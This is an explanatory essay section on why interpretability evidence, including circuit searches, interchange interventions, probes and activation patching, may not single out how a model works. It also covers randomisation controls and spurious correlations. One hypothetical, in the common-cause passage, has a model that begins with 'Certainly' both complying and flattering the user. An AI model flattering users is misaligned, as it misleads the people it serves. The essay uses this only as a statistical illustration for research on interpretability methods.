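Even edits that stay within the natural range may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

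They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for each one inside the network. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which replaces the activations for one variable with those from a run on another input and checks that the output changes as the algorithm requires. Both algorithms passed, and between them they could be matched to the network in 159 different ways.

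Wider networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. These are toy networks, and large language models may behave differently, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

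Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Interchange tests need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If the map may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. One assumption is that the activations still contain all the information in the input. A powerful enough map can then work out what the algorithm would output and choose activations that produce it, so the map does the computing instead of the network. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

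Restricting the maps to linear ones partly solves the problem. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, which suggests that they detected structure produced by training. But this restriction assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, and it may not store some concepts that way. Testing on new inputs also helps, because a map learned from limited data may fail to generalise even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists.

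A richer set of interventions can also help researchers choose between candidate circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which an input X is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't choose between them. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, because the real output becomes 1 while that circuit still gives 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

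### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found significant activity, because it tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests and some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on AI systems has the same weakness, because probes, circuit searches and other methods can all find plausible structure in networks with random weights.

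Its proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised versions of the network. If B is the number of randomised networks and k is how many of them score at least as well as the real one, then:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If the real network scores higher than all 20 randomised networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The test would have detected the overly flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, because if every random network also scores 100%, then k = B and p = 1.

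The paper tried this on probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies. BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, since words such as "terrible" are strong clues by themselves, and some of that information survives random layers. The probes' success was therefore poor evidence that the trained layers had computed anything.

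A second experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The randomised networks kept the model's trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the finding held, but the effect was smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

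The explanations this test can rule out depend on which weights the researcher randomises. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. Neither version can decide between two incompatible explanations if both fit the trained network better than the randomised ones.

### Feedback between one model and the next

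The graph from training data to weights to behaviour has no arrow from behaviour back to the data, but a model's behaviour can affect later training data. Developers reuse a model's outputs in training, as OpenAI did with answers that mentioned goblins, and a released model can change what people ask and publish.

Suppose a reward adds 2 mentions of goblins per 1,000 answers in each round of training, and reused outputs carry over 80% of the previous rate:

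new rate = 0.8 × old rate + 2

The rate of goblin mentions climbs from 0 to 2, 3.6 and about 4.9, and eventually levels off at 10. If developers then drop the reward for one round, the rate falls only to 8. They may conclude that the reward accounts for a fifth of the behaviour, although there would have been no goblin mentions without it. If they drop the reward permanently, mentions persist for several rounds, which can look like evidence that the reward was never the cause.

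Unrolling the graph over time, with a separate node for each round's data, removes the mistake in principle. An experimenter can then hold the reused outputs fixed while changing the reward, or remove both. In practice, a product usually has only one history, and its users' prompts change along with the model. Relatedly, the dead salmon paper acknowledges that its framework doesn't apply to systems without a fixed distribution of inputs.

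### Correlations with no common cause to find

Sometimes a search for the hidden driver fails because there isn't one. The philosopher Elliott Sober's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries. They correlate over time, but nobody thinks that they share a cause. Two habits of a developer's models could do the same over six releases:

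| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit A, per 1,000 answers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Habit B, per 1,000 answers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Across the six releases, the two rates have a correlation of 0.98. But A rises by 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, while B rises by 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the changes have a correlation of −1. Defenders of Reichenbach's principle reply that it doesn't apply to successive values of a trend, because they aren't independent samples. An investigator does better to compare changes as well as levels, and to treat six releases as very little data.

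Other correlations come from definitions. If a dart lands at random on a board, hitting a small circle correlates with hitting a larger circle around it, and no earlier event explains why. Similarly, any answer that mentions a goblin also mentions a creature. Constraints can also create correlations. When a 2 kg brick breaks in two, the weight of one piece determines the weight of the other. In an answer of fixed length, more code leaves less room for explanation.

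The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's counterexample is more troublesome because it has a common cause that doesn't screen off its effects. A factory's process makes a chemical 80% of the time, and releases a pollutant whenever it makes the chemical and only then. Once the process has started, the two appear together 80% of the time. If they were independent, they would appear together 64% of the time. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists.

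Language models come close to being a counterexample to the rule that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. Suppose a prompt leads a model to begin with "Certainly" 80% of the time, and that this word makes it both comply and flatter the user. Compliance and flattery still correlate among runs on that prompt, so the prompt doesn't screen them off. But the investigator can record the randomly chosen word, add it to the graph and find that the word screens them off. A true counterexample would need a chance process with no intermediate step to record, but software that draws words with a random number generator does have one.

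### The case for a limited claim

Most of these objections concern the inference from "this edit changed the output" to "this is how the model works". Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, show what an experimenter can still conclude by making that inference carefully. They studied small GPT-2 models that reason in hidden states instead of written text. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls. They took stored activations from a run in which 11 red balls remained and copied them into this one. If the copied activations encode the number of red balls left, the answer should change to 19.

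A model's attention layers store keys, which help determine which positions the model draws information from, and values, which hold that information. Copying the values from one run's later reasoning steps into another run made the new answer win in at least 99.6% of tests, while copying the keys alone had little effect. Ding and colleagues state that a mixture of one run's keys and another's values would not normally arise. They conclude that the values are sufficient to change the answer when combined with the other run's keys, not that keys are irrelevant in ordinary reasoning.

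Most of the objections above don't undermine that conclusion. It is about stored numbers, so relabelling a concept doesn't affect it. Other components could also be sufficient without contradicting it, and later training can't change it because it applies to one fixed set of weights. Backup components could hide an effect, but the researchers found an effect. An unnatural state weakens only the inference to ordinary runs, which the researchers tested further, including with edits that copied keys and values together. Controls are still needed to address the dead salmon objection, and the researchers ran several, such as using source problems with the same answer but different intermediate steps.

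A limited claim can be useful as well as safe. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic defence of DAS, which is that it lets people predict and control the model even if an edit sometimes works through a dormant pathway. That success may not carry over to new conditions, as with probes used only for monitoring. Ding and colleagues' results also varied between models. In one GPT-2 checkpoint, replacing the stored values with unrelated ones cut the original answer's success rate to 21.1%, which is good evidence that this model needed them. In a second, similar checkpoint, the evidence for this was inconclusive. In several models with 8 billion parameters, copying the reasoning steps had no effect, and the answer changed only when the researchers copied what the model had stored while processing the prompt.
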